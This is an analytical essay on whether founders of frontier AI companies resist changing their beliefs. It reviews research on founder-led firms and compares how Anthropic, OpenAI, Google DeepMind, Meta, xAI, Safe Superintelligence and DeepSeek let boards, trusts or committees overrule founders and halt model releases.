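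Some investors complained that Amodei would not take advice from experienced technology executives even on this dispute, according to 凤凰网. The same habit kept the limits in place, so anyone who approves of those limits should hesitate to call it a defect. Mills notes that Anthropic's Claude app reached first place in the US app store afterwards, so the refusal may have cost the company little or no revenue.

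Any mechanism that preserves a mistaken belief would also preserve a correct one. A company that hires people for their conviction may keep a sound safety rule through a bad year, and a founder who sees himself as responsible may refuse a profitable shortcut. But these mechanisms do not protect every part of a founding worldview equally. Contracts for computing power, for example, reinforce the plan to build AI but not the limits on building it. Persistence is therefore most valuable for beliefs that conflict with the company's financial incentives.

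Founders can make it easier to tell conviction from stubbornness by writing down in advance what would change their minds. Anthropic's founders partly did this in 2023 when they described their worst case, AI that nobody can control, but they did not specify which test results would show that it had arrived. Without such a list, they can judge each warning sign separately, and a founder who partly discounts each one may never act.

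## Do founder-led companies perform better and adapt more slowly?

Many people in Silicon Valley believe that founder-led companies adapt faster and perform better, though one might expect the reverse if founders find it hard to revise their beliefs. In 2024 the investor Paul Graham, a co-founder of Y Combinator, published an essay on "founder mode", his name for the way founders run companies when they don't copy professional managers. He wrote that business schools did not know it existed. Fortune (2024) agreed that it deserved study and presented Steve Jobs, Bill Gates and Jensen Huang as founders to learn from.

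A list of famous successes can't show how founders perform on average. Economists have studied that question since at least the 1980s without settling it. *Til Death Do Us Part* (2022) found considerable disagreement over whether founders who stay on as chief executive raise or lower a company's value.

### Large listed companies

*Founder-CEOs, Investment Decisions, and Stock Market Performance* (Fahlenbrach, 2009) compared founders with other chief executives at 2,327 large American companies between 1992 and 2002. Founders ran 361 of them at some point. An investor who put equal amounts into every founder-led company from 1993 to 2002 would have earned 8.3 percentage points a year more than a standard model of share returns predicts. Leaving out technology companies reduced the gap to 5.8 points. After allowing for industry, company age, the chief executive's own shareholding and many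 other differences, the gap was 4.4 points.

This excess return means that founder-led companies did better than investors expected in those years, and they may not do so in other years. If investors had known that founders were good for a company, they would have bid up its shares in advance, and later buyers would have earned ordinary returns. An earlier study of 47 founder-led companies between 1980 and 1991 found no overall effect.

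Investors also valued founder-led companies more highly relative to their assets. Fahlenbrach measured this with Tobin's Q, roughly a company's market value divided by the book value of its assets. It averaged 2.50 at founder-led companies and 1.76 at the others. Some of that gap arises because founder-led companies are younger and in faster-growing industries. When he compared years under the founder with years under a successor at the same company, Q was about 13% higher under the founder.

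Founders also spent more. In the same-company comparison, research budgets were about 22% higher under founders and capital spending about 38% higher, relative to the average company. Fahlenbrach's other methods give much larger figures. One implies that having a founder in charge raises yearly capital spending by 15.5% of a company's assets, which is hard to believe when the average company spent 6.2% of its assets in total. The finding that founders spend more is more believable than the size of these estimates. If founders in general tend to invest heavily, some of the AI developers' spending on computing power may have little to do with their founders' views on AI risk.

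A founder may keep his job because the company is doing well, which makes comparisons like these hard to interpret. Adams, Almeida and Ferreira (2005) tried to address this problem in *Understanding the Relationship between Founder-CEOs and Firm Performance*. They studied 321 companies from the Fortune 500 list between 1992 and 1999, of which 50 had a founder in charge at some point. They needed factors that affect whether a founder is chief executive but don't otherwise affect performance. They chose the number of people who founded the company and the share of them who had died before 1992, because both affect how many founders are available to run it.

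A simple comparison suggested that a company with the average Tobin's Q of 2.05 would lose 0.37 if its chief executive were not a founder. When Adams and colleagues used founder deaths and the number of founders to estimate the effect, the loss rose to 3, which is impossible because Q cannot fall below zero. They thought that figure was too large, and a different model using the same information gave 0.78. All three estimates show an advantage for founder-led companies, but they differ too much for any to be a reliable measure of how much founders add. Companies whose founders have died also tend to be old. Adams and colleagues adjusted for age, but if their adjustment was imperfect, the estimates based on founder deaths would include the advantages of being a young company.

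They also found, more surprisingly, that founders were more likely to step down after unusually good results as well as after bad ones. A founder can more easily choose his successor after strong results, and he may be unwilling to leave until the company is in good shape. Simple comparisons between founder-led companies and others may therefore understate what founders contribute, because some of the most successful companies are no longer founder-led. The version Adams and colleagues published in 2009 ended with "a largely positive view of founder control in large US corporations".

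Investors have not always shared that view. In a 1985 study of sudden deaths of senior executives at 53 listed companies, Johnson and colleagues found that share prices rose if the executive was also the founder. The rise may have more to do with the founder's voting power than with ability, because a founder's death can break up a large block of shares and make a takeover at a high price more likely.

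### Start-ups whose founders let go

Among private companies, those whose founders keep control appear to perform worse. In *The Throne vs. the Kingdom*, Wasserman (2017) studied 6,130 American start-ups and found that those whose founders were still chief executive or controlled the board were worth significantly less. The news site SmartCompany put the difference at more than 20%. Wasserman argues that start-ups need money and skills from outsiders, who want a say in return, so founders who refuse to share power end up in control of less valuable companies.

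That doesn't show that a founder's control makes a company worse. Investors compete hardest to fund the most promising start-ups, and each funding round reduces the founder's control, so companies whose founders have less control would tend to be worth more even if founders and hired managers were equally good. According to strategy+business' *For Startups Giving Up Control Is Key to Creating Value*, Wasserman also warned that giving up control to venture capitalists can increase the pressure to take big risks.

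Studies of founder replacement face the same selection problem. *Founder Replacement and Startup Performance* (Ewens and Marx, 2018) used data on 11,929 venture-backed start-ups founded between 1995 and 2008. About 15% replaced at least one founder. In a simple comparison, these companies were less likely to go public or be sold successfully.

An invented example shows how that could happen even if replacement helps. Suppose 50 start-ups are healthy and 50 are in trouble. A new chief executive raises the chance of success from 40% to 50% at a healthy company, and from 5% to 10% at a troubled one. Investors mostly step in at troubled companies, so they replace the founder at 40 of those and at 10 of the healthy ones.

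| | Healthy companies | Troubled companies | Expected successes | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investors replace the founder | 10, at 50% | 40, at 10% | 9 of 50 | 18% |
| Founder stays | 40, at 40% | 10, at 5% | 16.5 of 50 | 33% |

Replacement helps every company in the example, yet the companies that replaced their founder succeed about half as often.

To get round this, Ewens and Marx looked at non-compete agreements, which stop employees from leaving to join a rival. When a state makes these easier to enforce, outside executives become harder to hire and investors replace fewer founders. Fourteen states changed their rules, some making enforcement easier and others making it harder. Replacements that happened because of these changes made a successful listing or sale more likely, the opposite of what the simple comparison shows. The benefit was larger when the founder had held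 a top job, and when he then left the company altogether. These estimates could be wrong because non-compete rules also affect how easily a start-up hires engineers or loses them to competitors, which could change its fortunes whoever is in charge.

An average can also hide very different outcomes. Chen and Thompson (2021), in *New Firm Performance and the Replacement of Founder-CEOs*, followed 4,172 Danish start-ups. Those that replaced the founder were much more likely to fail, but the survivors grew considerably faster. Chen and Thompson argue that founders are replaced most often when a weak founder is holding back a good business or a strong founder has better opportunities than rescuing a bad business.

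### When a founder dies

The causes of a founder's sudden death are usually unrelated to the business. *Do Entrepreneurs Matter?* (Becker and Hvide, 2015) matched each of 205 young Norwegian companies whose majority owner had died with a similar company, started in the same year, whose founder was still alive. The two groups had looked alike until the year before the death. Afterwards, the companies that lost their founder were 13 percentage points less likely to be active in the first two years and 14 points less likely in the third to fifth. By 2010, 20% of them had gone bankrupt, compared with 10% of the matched companies.

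The final version of the study, *Entrepreneur Death and Startup Performance* (2022), covers nearly 1,500 deaths and counts anyone who owned at least 10% of the company at the start as an entrepreneur. Small start-ups mostly suffered by closing, while sales at larger ones fell by about 60% on average. Monash Business School's *Can a company survive the sudden death of an entrepreneur?* explains that Becker and Hvide ruled out simple disruption as the cause by also examining the deaths of chief executives who had not founded the company, which did much less damage.

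The two versions differ on when a company stops depending on its founder. In the first, the effect was weaker at companies more than seven years old and disappeared among the largest fifth, though these were not big companies, since the fifth just below them had five to eight employees. The later version found lasting harm at companies more than eight years old and at larger start-ups. Both versions are weak evidence about a developer with thousands of staff. A founder's death also leaves no time to prepare a successor, whereas Hassabis handed Google DeepMind to a long-serving colleague and stayed on as chairman.

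A start-up's employees may depend on its founder for longer than its sales do. *The Evolving Impact of Founders on Startup Employee Retention* (2026) uses American census records and again treats founders' early deaths as the test. More employees left after a founder's departure, and the effect was stronger in older and larger start-ups and among employees who had worked with the founder for longer. As at the Stanford companies, the employees who know a founder's imprint best are among the most likely to leave.

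### Management and judgement

Founders seem to be worse at routine management. The World Management Survey scores companies on practices such as setting targets, tracking results and dealing with poor performers. *Are Founder CEOs Good Managers?* (Bennett, Lawrence and Sadun, 2016) used the survey to compare types of owner and manager, and found that companies with a founder as chief executive scored lowest. Quartz's *We finally have proof that visionary founders make the worst CEOs* puts the sample at more than 13,000 companies in 32 countries. Founder-led companies were 9.4% less productive on average, and scores typically rose when someone else took over.

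Bennett and colleagues tested three explanations for the low scores and found support for two: some founders don't realise how weak their companies' practices are, and some prefer inefficient practices that keep power in their own hands. They found no sign that differences in countries' institutions mattered. Both supported explanations could easily apply to strategy too, though the survey does not cover it. Most of the companies were manufacturers. Sadun told Business Insider, in *Here's Proof That Most Founders Make Bad CEOs*, that the researchers had looked less at start-ups, where having a founder in charge might not be bad.

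Founders also tend to be more confident than hired CEOs. Lee, Hwang and Chen (2017), in *Are founder CEOs more overconfident than professional CEOs?*, compared the two at large American companies. Founders used more optimistic language on Twitter and in calls with investors, which could just be salesmanship. Their profit forecasts were also more often too high, which is harder to explain away. The way they exercised their stock options suggested that they thought the market undervalued their companies, a belief that would cost them money if it was wrong. *Does Founder CEO Status Affect Firm Risk Taking?* reports a similar pattern from a survey of Chinese chief executives, in which founders took more risks than hired managers.

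Forecasting next year's profit is much easier than forecasting what advanced AI will do, and the market corrects errors in profit forecasts within months. If founders are overconfident even about profits, there is little reason to expect them to be better calibrated on questions where correction comes late or never.

### Do founders slow change down?

*Founder Turnover and Organizational Change* (2024), by Minjae Kim and J. Daniel Kim, is the one large direct test. It uses American census data to examine whether start-ups change more or less after losing a founder, and it too relies on founders' early deaths. According to Rice Business' *Founder Turnover Can Leave Startups Stranded*, the data cover 33,000 start-ups between 1990 and 2015, and a company counted as having changed if it moved to a new industry or location.

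Companies that lost a founder became less likely to change. The two researchers' institutions give different figures for the drop. Rice puts it at about 24%, while Knowledge at Wharton's *What Happens to a Business When the Founder Leaves* puts it at about 50%, and neither explains the difference. Both report a larger effect in recessions, when a company might most need to adapt. The researchers argue that a big change requires someone with the authority to move money and people, and in a young company that person is usually the founder.

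However, a founder's death reduced change by less when the founder had long experience in the company's own industry, which suggests that such founders had been partly holding change back. Tim Westergren, an amateur musician and a co-founder of Pandora, kept its curated online radio for years while Spotify was winning listeners with songs on demand. J. Willard Marriott, by contrast, moved from root beer to hot food and then to hotels. Amodei, Sutskever and Hassabis had all worked in AI research before they founded their companies, so on this evidence they belong with the founders who do less to help their companies change.

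Research on more established organisations suggests the opposite. Haveman and Khaire (2004) cite several older studies in which strategy often changed after founders left, partly because their successors tended to come from outside. Ahrens, Kowalzick and colleagues (2025) argue in *Crisis Reveals Character* that founders and founding families choose different turnaround strategies because founders act as independent entrepreneurs, while families have relatives to think about.

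Kim and Kim's result counts against the simple idea that founders make companies rigid. It fits Zuckerberg's sudden overhaul of Meta's AI effort, and Polaroid, whose managers kept Land's idea of the business long after he gave up control. But a change of industry or address is a crude measure of adaptation. If OpenAI turned from a nonprofit into a company with shareholders, stopped publishing its research and rewrote its safety rules, this measure would record no change. It would also count a start-up as having adapted if it moved into a hopeless new business.

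### Voting control as a company ages

A founder who holds most of the votes can stay after his advantages have gone. Many companies make this possible with dual-class stock, which gives founders shares with extra votes. If each founder share has ten votes and every other share has one, founders who own more than one eleventh of the company, about 9.1%, hold most of the votes.

In *The Untenable Case for Perpetual Dual-Class Stock* (2017), Lucian Bebchuk and Kobi Kastiel argued against letting founders keep control indefinitely through shares with extra votes. They accepted that a founder may be the best person to lead a company when it lists, but markets change and the founder's skills may matter less over time. Founders also tend to sell shares while keeping voting control, so they bear less of the cost of their mistakes. They have little reason to give up control voluntarily, even if doing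 so would make the company worth more. Bebchuk and Kastiel wanted this control to expire unless the other shareholders voted to extend it.

Suppose a plan would reduce a company's value by $100 million but is worth $15 million to its founder personally, perhaps in fame or the satisfaction of pursuing his vision. If he owns 30% of the company, the plan costs him $30 million and he drops it. If he has sold down to 10%, it costs him $10 million and he goes ahead.

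*The Life-Cycle of Dual Class Firm Valuation*, by Martijn Cremers, Beni Lauterbach and Anete Pajuste, found that American dual-class companies had higher average valuations at listing than similar companies with one class of shares, but that this advantage had disappeared about six to nine years later. This matches Bebchuk and Kastiel's prediction. However, companies leave the group when they fail, are bought or give up their second class of shares, so the older dual-class companies are only some of those that originally listed.

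Defenders of founder control reply that a founder may be right about a plan he cannot prove to investors, and that he needs control to carry it out while they doubt him. Zohar Goshen and Assaf Hamdani made this case in *Corporate Control and Idiosyncratic Vision* (2016). The higher research spending that Fahlenbrach found under founders is consistent with this, but he compared chief executives, not share classes. Founder control also protects a wrong plan just as well and for just as long. Still, a collapsing share price, a lawsuit or a staff revolt can persuade even a founder with a majority of votes to leave.

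If SpaceX and Anthropic, which both listed in 2026, followed the average, their valuation advantage would run out between 2032 and 2035. If AI transforms society as early as Anthropic's founders thought possible in 2023, they may make their most important decisions while shareholders have the least reason to object to their control, judging by past companies.

### Why the results conflict

Much of the disagreement comes from the companies that each team studied and from what it counted as doing well.

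| Study | Typical company | What counted as doing well | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fahlenbrach | Large, listed, about 20 years old if founder-led | Share returns and valuation | Better with a founder |
| Adams and colleagues | Fortune 500 | Valuation and profit | Better with a founder |
| Wasserman | Private start-up | Valuation | Worse if the founder keeps control |
| Ewens and Marx | Start-up with venture capital | Listing or good sale | Better if investors replace the founder |
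| Becker and Hvide | Small and young | Survival and sales | Worse if the founder dies |
| Bennett and colleagues | Medium or large manufacturer | Management scores and productivity | Worse with a founder |

Some of these findings are compatible. Founders who still run Fortune 500 companies have already gone twenty years without failing or being pushed out, so they are probably better at the job than most founders were at the start. The venture-backed companies replaced a founder when investors had found somebody suitable, while the Norwegian ones lost theirs without warning. Both results can hold because a founder can be very hard to replace overnight and still be the wrong person to run the company five years later.

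Other conflicting findings are harder to reconcile. Bennett and colleagues found lower productivity at founder-led companies, while Adams and colleagues found higher profits relative to assets. The samples differ in country, industry and size, and nobody has measured both outcomes in the same companies.

Frontier AI developers don't fit any row of the table, so applying any of its effect sizes to them would be a guess. Anthropic is as young as a start-up, but it has the revenue of a large listed company and went public only a few weeks ago. A nonprofit foundation oversees OpenAI.

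### What the studies leave out

These researchers measured whether a company survived, grew, or made its shareholders richer, but not whether it harmed outsiders. By their measures, a developer that released a dangerous model and suffered no consequences would score well, while Anthropic's decision to delay the first Claude would have scored badly.

A large shareholding, which economists often treat as the cure for a founder's bad incentives, partly protects other shareholders but does little for anyone else. In the example above, a founder who owned 100% of the company would bear all of the $100 million loss and would refuse the plan. If the $100 million were damage to strangers, he would bear none of it unless a court made him pay, and a plan that brought him $15 million would look attractive however many shares he held. Founder control may even help the public in some cases, because a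 founder with enough votes can delay a profitable product for safety when his shareholders would not. A fall in the company's share price would then be evidence that founder control was protecting the public.

No one measured whether founders change strategy when they should, either. A researcher would have to establish what evidence a founder had at the time and decide what a sensible person would have done with it, before looking at the outcome. This is hard for a radio service and much harder for AI, where informed people still disagree about which evidence counts.

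Comparing the seven AI developers with one another would be of little use at present, because only Google DeepMind has a chief executive who neither founded the company nor answers to a founder who runs its parent. That executive, Kavukcuoglu, has held the job only since August.

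## Who can overrule the founders today?

In an American company, shareholders normally elect the directors, who hire and dismiss the chief executive. A chief executive who holds most of the votes is very hard to remove, because he can replace any director who tries. Mark Zuckerberg has that security at Meta and Elon Musk has it at SpaceX, but Sam Altman does not have it at OpenAI. Dario Amodei has some of it at Anthropic, but he shares his votes with six colleagues, and those votes elect only three of the company's seven directors.

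The power to block a release is more useful for settling whether a model is ready than the power to dismiss a chief executive, which is slow and drastic. OpenAI has a body that can block releases, and Anthropic has one for certain releases. At the other five developers, the people who run the company seem to make the decision.

### Anthropic's five kinds of stock

Anthropic calls its governance structure "novel" in Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed two days before its shares began trading. It has five classes of stock:

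| Class | Main holders | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | 49.9% of general votes between them | Yes |
| F | A company that the seven co-founders own | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |
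| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes |

General votes elect the other three directors and decide shareholder resolutions, so the founders win these votes as long as most founders agree. Large investors have little say. Zinner, using the final prospectus, puts Amazon's stake at 14.6% and Google's at 13.4%, and both hold Class N shares.

The founders' majority does not depend on how much of Anthropic they own. Each has about 240 million Class A shares and has pledged to give away 80% of their equity, according to *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The article's figures imply that the seven together own roughly a tenth of the company and would own about 2% after keeping their pledges. They would still cast 50.1% of the general votes. They would then lose little money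 from a bad decision, which worries critics of dual-class stock, but they would also gain little from rushing a product to market.

Four founders can currently direct the Class F share. If no majority of them agrees, its votes split in proportion to the Class A votes.

### What the trust can and cannot do

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes from the October filing that the trust elects a majority of the board but has no authority over daily management or strategy. Trustees influence the company mainly by choosing directors and giving advice, though Anthropic also needs their approval for certain reports on a model's risks. Before the listing, loops found, Anthropic also had to notify the trust before taking certain steps, such as transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else, which would give the trust time to act through its directors.

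Four of the five trustee seats were filled at the time of the listing. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The other trustees are former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs and Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank. Trustees serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees by majority vote. When it announced Bernanke's appointment in July, Anthropic (2026) stressed that trustees hold no equity in the company and are independent of its management and investors.

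Financial independence doesn't guarantee that trustees will disagree with the founders when they should. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) quotes Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, calling the arrangement "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". The founders helped select the first trustees, which Frazier thought could preserve the company's mission or raise doubts about the trustees' independence.

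One of the trust's four board seats is a "designated" seat. If the trust picks someone for it, or removes its occupant without alleging misconduct, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and send it to a vote of employees, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), which relays a TechCrunch report. Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and one of its founders, sits on that committee. Stock exchange rules normally require independent directors on such committees, but Anthropic is exempt because the trust controls its board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report.

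In a serious dispute, the trust and the founders can therefore each count on filling three seats, while employees may decide the seventh. This fits the plan that Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described in September, under which employees would cast tie-breaking votes on some issues. Mowshowitz reads the October filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

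Anthropic's employees know more about its models than any trustee does, and some would probably notice a danger first. But the company has screened its staff for agreement with its mission, so they may share the founders' mistakes. Many also own stock whose price could fall if the company delayed a model. The many people who joined in 2026 might vote differently from the early employees, but nobody can know how until there is a vote.

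Public shareholders can do little if they think someone is ignoring the trust's rules. To enforce the trust agreement in court, an investor or group must hold at least 10% of a defined pool of voting shares for a year and stay above 10% until the case ends. *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question* (Sharma, 2026) explains that the pool excludes the founders' special share and any shares the trustees own. At the listing price, such a stake would cost tens of billions of dollars, and someone who first invested at the listing could not qualify before November 2027. The company, the voting trustees and the founders' company can enforce the agreement without meeting this threshold, so most of those able to enforce it are insiders.

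### When most founders have left

The Class F share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three of the seven founders as members for 90 days. Until then, as founders leave, power becomes more concentrated in those who remain. With seven members, four must agree on how to vote. If only three remained, two would presumably be enough, and those two would control a majority of Anthropic's general votes.

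After the share disappears, Class A holders would elect the three directors whom the founders now choose. The board would also divide into three groups of similar size, with staggered three-year terms. Companies once used staggered terms mainly to slow hostile takeovers, because a buyer has to win more than one election to replace most of the board. Anthropic's trust would still elect a majority because its Class T share has no expiry date, so staggered terms would mostly slow changes in the minority of seats that ordinary shareholders elect.

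Mowshowitz concludes that the trust will run Anthropic once enough founders have left, though he thinks it looks like "a good governance body, not an AI safety body". Its current members have run a health organisation, a think tank and a central bank, and none is known mainly for work on AI safety. They may be less able than the founders to judge a technical argument that a model is safe. But they might find it easier to question the founders' original argument for entering the race, because they haven't built their careers on it.

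The founders' departure would also help show whether belief or voting power explains what Anthropic does. If the company kept the same strategy after the special share was gone, the founders' votes could no longer explain it. But trustees chosen by earlier trustees might still carry on the founders' beliefs.

### OpenAI's two boards

OpenAI's commercial business has been a public benefit corporation since October 2025. The nonprofit OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of it, according to Stokel-Walker, but can appoint and remove all of its directors. Neither Altman nor any investor can gain a board seat by buying more shares.

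A memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general confirmed that power. It also authorized the Foundation's Safety and Security Committee to require changes to safety procedures, including halting a model's release even when the model meets OpenAI's own safety thresholds. Under OpenAI's agreements with California and Delaware, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' financial interests, on safety and security questions.

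However, the people who are supposed to supervise the business are largely those who direct it. When the new structure began, every Foundation director except Zico Kolter also sat on the company's board, including Altman. Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, chairs the safety committee. In September 2026 the Foundation appointed Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI. He attends the company's board meetings as a non-voting observer.

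Directors who sit on both boards are well informed, but they would have to overrule decisions they had helped make. Ellen Aprill, a specialist in nonprofit tax law, thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mostly have given out grants. But she told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors, "it’s hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

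California's role makes it harder for OpenAI to change the rules alone, but the attorney general could agree to relax them. One observer told Fortune (2026) that if the structure kept OpenAI from selling shares at a good price, he would not be surprised if the company asked for changes. Because the attorney general is elected, the agreement also depends partly on who holds the office and how much attention that person pays to it.

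### The other five developers

DeepMind's founders gave up ownership when they sold the company to Google. Koray Kavukcuoglu runs Google DeepMind and answers to Sundar Pichai, who answers to Alphabet's board. Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, hold a little over half of Alphabet's votes through shares with ten votes each, so they can choose its board. Any of these people can overrule Demis Hassabis on a release.

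Zuckerberg is Meta's chairman and chief executive, and in 2025 he held about 61% of the shareholder votes, enough to outvote all other shareholders combined. In 2019, about 68% of the votes from outside shareholders supported a proposal for an independent chairman, but it failed because Zuckerberg opposed it.

Musk's position is even stronger because xAI is now part of SpaceX, where he has 84% of the votes. Both boards could legally dismiss their chief executive, but the directors would know that he could then vote them out.

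Safe Superintelligence and DeepSeek are private and disclose far less. Ilya Sutskever leads Safe Superintelligence. Its agreements with investors are not public, so outsiders can't tell whether Nvidia or anyone else has a veto. Liang Wenfeng owned most of DeepSeek, according to Chinese company records from early 2025. The Chinese government has more power over him than any shareholder does, since it regulates public AI services and could block DeepSeek's. It could also press DeepSeek to move faster.

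| Developer | Who elects directors | Who can remove the chief executive | Who can stop a release | Who can change these rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Trust elects four; founders' share decides three | Board majority | Chief executive and a safety officer; board or trust in some cases | Several bodies acting together |
| OpenAI | Foundation | Company board, which the Foundation can replace | Chief executive; Foundation's safety committee | Foundation, within its agreements with two states |
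| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders, mainly Page and Brin | Pichai | Managers at the unit and Alphabet | Alphabet |
| Meta | Zuckerberg, in practice | Board, but he can replace it | Zuckerberg | Zuckerberg, in practice |
| xAI | Musk, in practice | SpaceX's board, but he can replace it | Musk | Musk, in practice |
| Safe Superintelligence | Not public | Not public | Probably Sutskever | Not public |
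| DeepSeek | Liang, as main owner | Liang | Liang; Chinese regulators | Liang, within Chinese law |

### A dispute over six months

Suppose a developer's safety committee wants to hold back a finished model for six months, but the chief executive refuses and wants to release it next week.

At Anthropic, the committee is the board's safety and risk committee, which helps oversee model safety. Its members in October were the Novartis chief executive Vas Narasimhan and the former White House official Chris Liddell. But under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the chief executive and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether the risk assessment and the release plan are good enough. Sharma asks how the company would resolve a disagreement between management, the board and the trust. Frazier found no explicit rule that management must defer to the board on a release.

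If Amodei relies heavily on the argument that releasing the model adds little risk because other companies' models are already dangerous, the policy requires both the board and the trust to approve the risk report. Either can then stop the release by withholding approval, without dismissing anyone. This is the only point at which trustees decide directly about a model. Amodei would be using a version of the founders' own argument for entering the field, that the danger will exist whatever Anthropic does.

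If he argues instead that the model is safe on its own merits, he does not need the trust's approval. Narasimhan and Liddell would have to take the dispute to the full board, which can give orders to or replace a chief executive. With all seven seats filled, the trust's directors would win four to three if they voted together. But one seat was vacant at the end of October, and loops lists three sitting directors from the trust and three from shareholders. Before the listing, the chief executive broke ties unless he had a conflict of interest. If that rule still applies, Amodei could settle a tied vote about his own release.

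The trust could respond by filling the empty seat. If this is the designated seat, the nominating committee could refuse the trust's choice and ask employees to vote. By then the model might have been on sale for weeks. Anthropic could withdraw it, because customers use Claude on computers that Anthropic or its partners control, but that would not undo any harm the model had already caused. A united majority of directors could eventually force the delay, and the founders' 50.1% would not let them remove the trust's four directors. If Mowshowitz reads the filing correctly, the founders would need employees on their side to win.

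OpenAI's staff would begin in much the same way. An internal Safety Advisory Group would assess the risks and recommend safeguards, and Altman or someone he designates would decide. But Kolter's committee can order the model held back, and Altman has no formal power to stop it. The committee doesn't have to show that the model fails OpenAI's safety tests.

If Altman released the model anyway, the Foundation could replace the company's directors with people willing to dismiss him. But most of those voting, including Altman, would be deciding whether to keep their own seats. California's attorney general could also go to court, though probably not within a week. The Foundation's board might instead pressure the committee or change its members. Among the seven developers, OpenAI's committee has the clearest power to stop a release, but enforcing its decision could still require a fight like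 the one over Altman's dismissal in 2023.

At Google DeepMind, the safety committee would be a council of Google staff. Kavukcuoglu could refuse its request, and the council could appeal to Pichai. If Pichai sided with Kavukcuoglu, only Alphabet's board could overrule him, and Page and Brin can replace that board. Hassabis might have influence as the unit's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist, but neither title comes with a known veto.

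The dispute would end much sooner at Meta and xAI. Staff could argue, resign or warn the public, and directors could object, but Zuckerberg or Musk could still release the model and keep his job. At DeepSeek, only Liang or the Chinese government could hold the model back. DeepSeek also publishes its models' weights, the numbers anyone needs to run a model on their own computers, so nobody could recall a model after release.

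Safe Superintelligence fits the example least well, since it does not plan to sell anything before it has built safe superintelligence. A dispute there would more likely be about whether to keep training a model or start using it inside the company. At other developers too, a rule about releases does not stop the company from using a dangerous model internally to build the next one.

### Protection or insulation?

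Supporters of founder control see it as protection from investors. Anthropic's founders can postpone a profitable product without fear that shareholders will replace them. Because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, its directors also have a legal reason to put safety ahead of some profit. Anthropic expects its founders to use their votes this way, describing them in its filing as "distinctly equipped to be stewards of our mission". The company's refusal to drop its limits on military use shows that the founders will sometimes withstand pressure from a powerful customer, though shareholders had not tried to make the company drop those limits.

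Critics say the same votes shield founders from correction. Investors often want faster growth, but they may also notice that a founder's plan is failing before the founder does. More importantly, founders with a secure majority can defy directors who want caution as easily as investors who want speed.

Which reading is right depends partly on who is more likely to be mistaken, and that can differ between decisions. A power to block a decision but not to order one avoids some of this problem. OpenAI's safety committee can stop a release but cannot order one, so a mistake by the committee wastes time and money, while a mistake by Altman could release a dangerous model. Anthropic's requirement that both the board and the trust approve certain risk reports works similarly. The founders' special share does not favor caution in this way.

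Delay can also do harm, for example by keeping a useful medical model from patients or letting a careless rival take the lead. Founders who believe the entry argument will take the second harm seriously, and a committee that agrees with them may rarely use its power. These rules also cover only individual models, not the decision to stay in the race. Anthropic's trust cannot set strategy, and OpenAI's committee can halt a release but does not decide what the company should build next. Changing a founding belief about racing would require persuading the founders or winning a majority of the board, and at Meta and xAI even that majority would not be secure.

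## What happened when others tried to overrule the founders?

DeepMind and OpenAI have had five struggles over who held final authority. The side with the legal right did not always win, so the outcomes are a useful check on the written rules. Founders were sometimes the challengers, as when DeepMind's founders tried to become independent of an owner and one OpenAI founder tried to take charge of the others.

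### DeepMind asks for independence, 2014–2021

Google owned all of DeepMind after the 2014 sale, so the founders had no votes and could only negotiate to defend the conditions they had bargained for. The Wall Street Journal later reported that DeepMind's leaders told employees at a 2017 retreat in Scotland that they planned to separate from Google. One of their ideas was to use a legal structure like those of nonprofits, because they thought no single company should control AI as powerful as what they hoped to build.

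Google turned DeepMind down after years of negotiations. DeepMind told its staff in late April 2021 that the talks were over, according to The Verge Today, citing the Journal. Hassabis also told them that a board made up mostly of senior Google executives would review the ethics of DeepMind's work, although the founders had asked for an independent board in 2014.

Google's ownership of DeepMind would have been enough to decide the matter, but DeepMind also needed Google's money. DeepMind lost £477 million in 2019, and Alphabet wrote off £1.1 billion of DeepMind's debts that year. The founders could have resigned and asked colleagues to follow, but they would have lost their code, their models and access to Google's computers. At the time, few other companies could have paid to replace all of these.

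DeepMind has since moved closer to its owner. Google merged it with another of its AI laboratories in 2023 and put Hassabis in charge of both. When he stepped down in August 2026, Google made his successor, Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior vice president instead of chief executive. *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) cites three anonymous DeepMind engineers who describe this as a loss of independence. One calls it a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". A Google spokesperson denied that power was moving to California and said DeepMind would keep its own leadership and its freedom in research. Three engineers can't speak for the whole staff, but the change of title suggests that DeepMind is now less separate from Google.

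### Musk asks for control of OpenAI, 2017–2018

Elon Musk was OpenAI's co-chair and largest donor, but he had only one vote on its board. He couldn't buy more, because a nonprofit has no shares. In 2017, the founders' plan to create a for-profit company gave him a chance to seek control. By OpenAI's account, he wanted a majority of the equity, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive.

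When Ilya Sutskever and Greg Brockman objected, Musk wrote that he had had enough and would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying. OpenAI says that LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman then covered salaries and running costs.

In early 2018 Musk proposed folding OpenAI into Tesla, his car company, because he thought only Tesla could realistically provide enough money to compete with Google. The others refused again. Musk left the board in February, and the public explanation was that Tesla's AI work created a conflict of interest.

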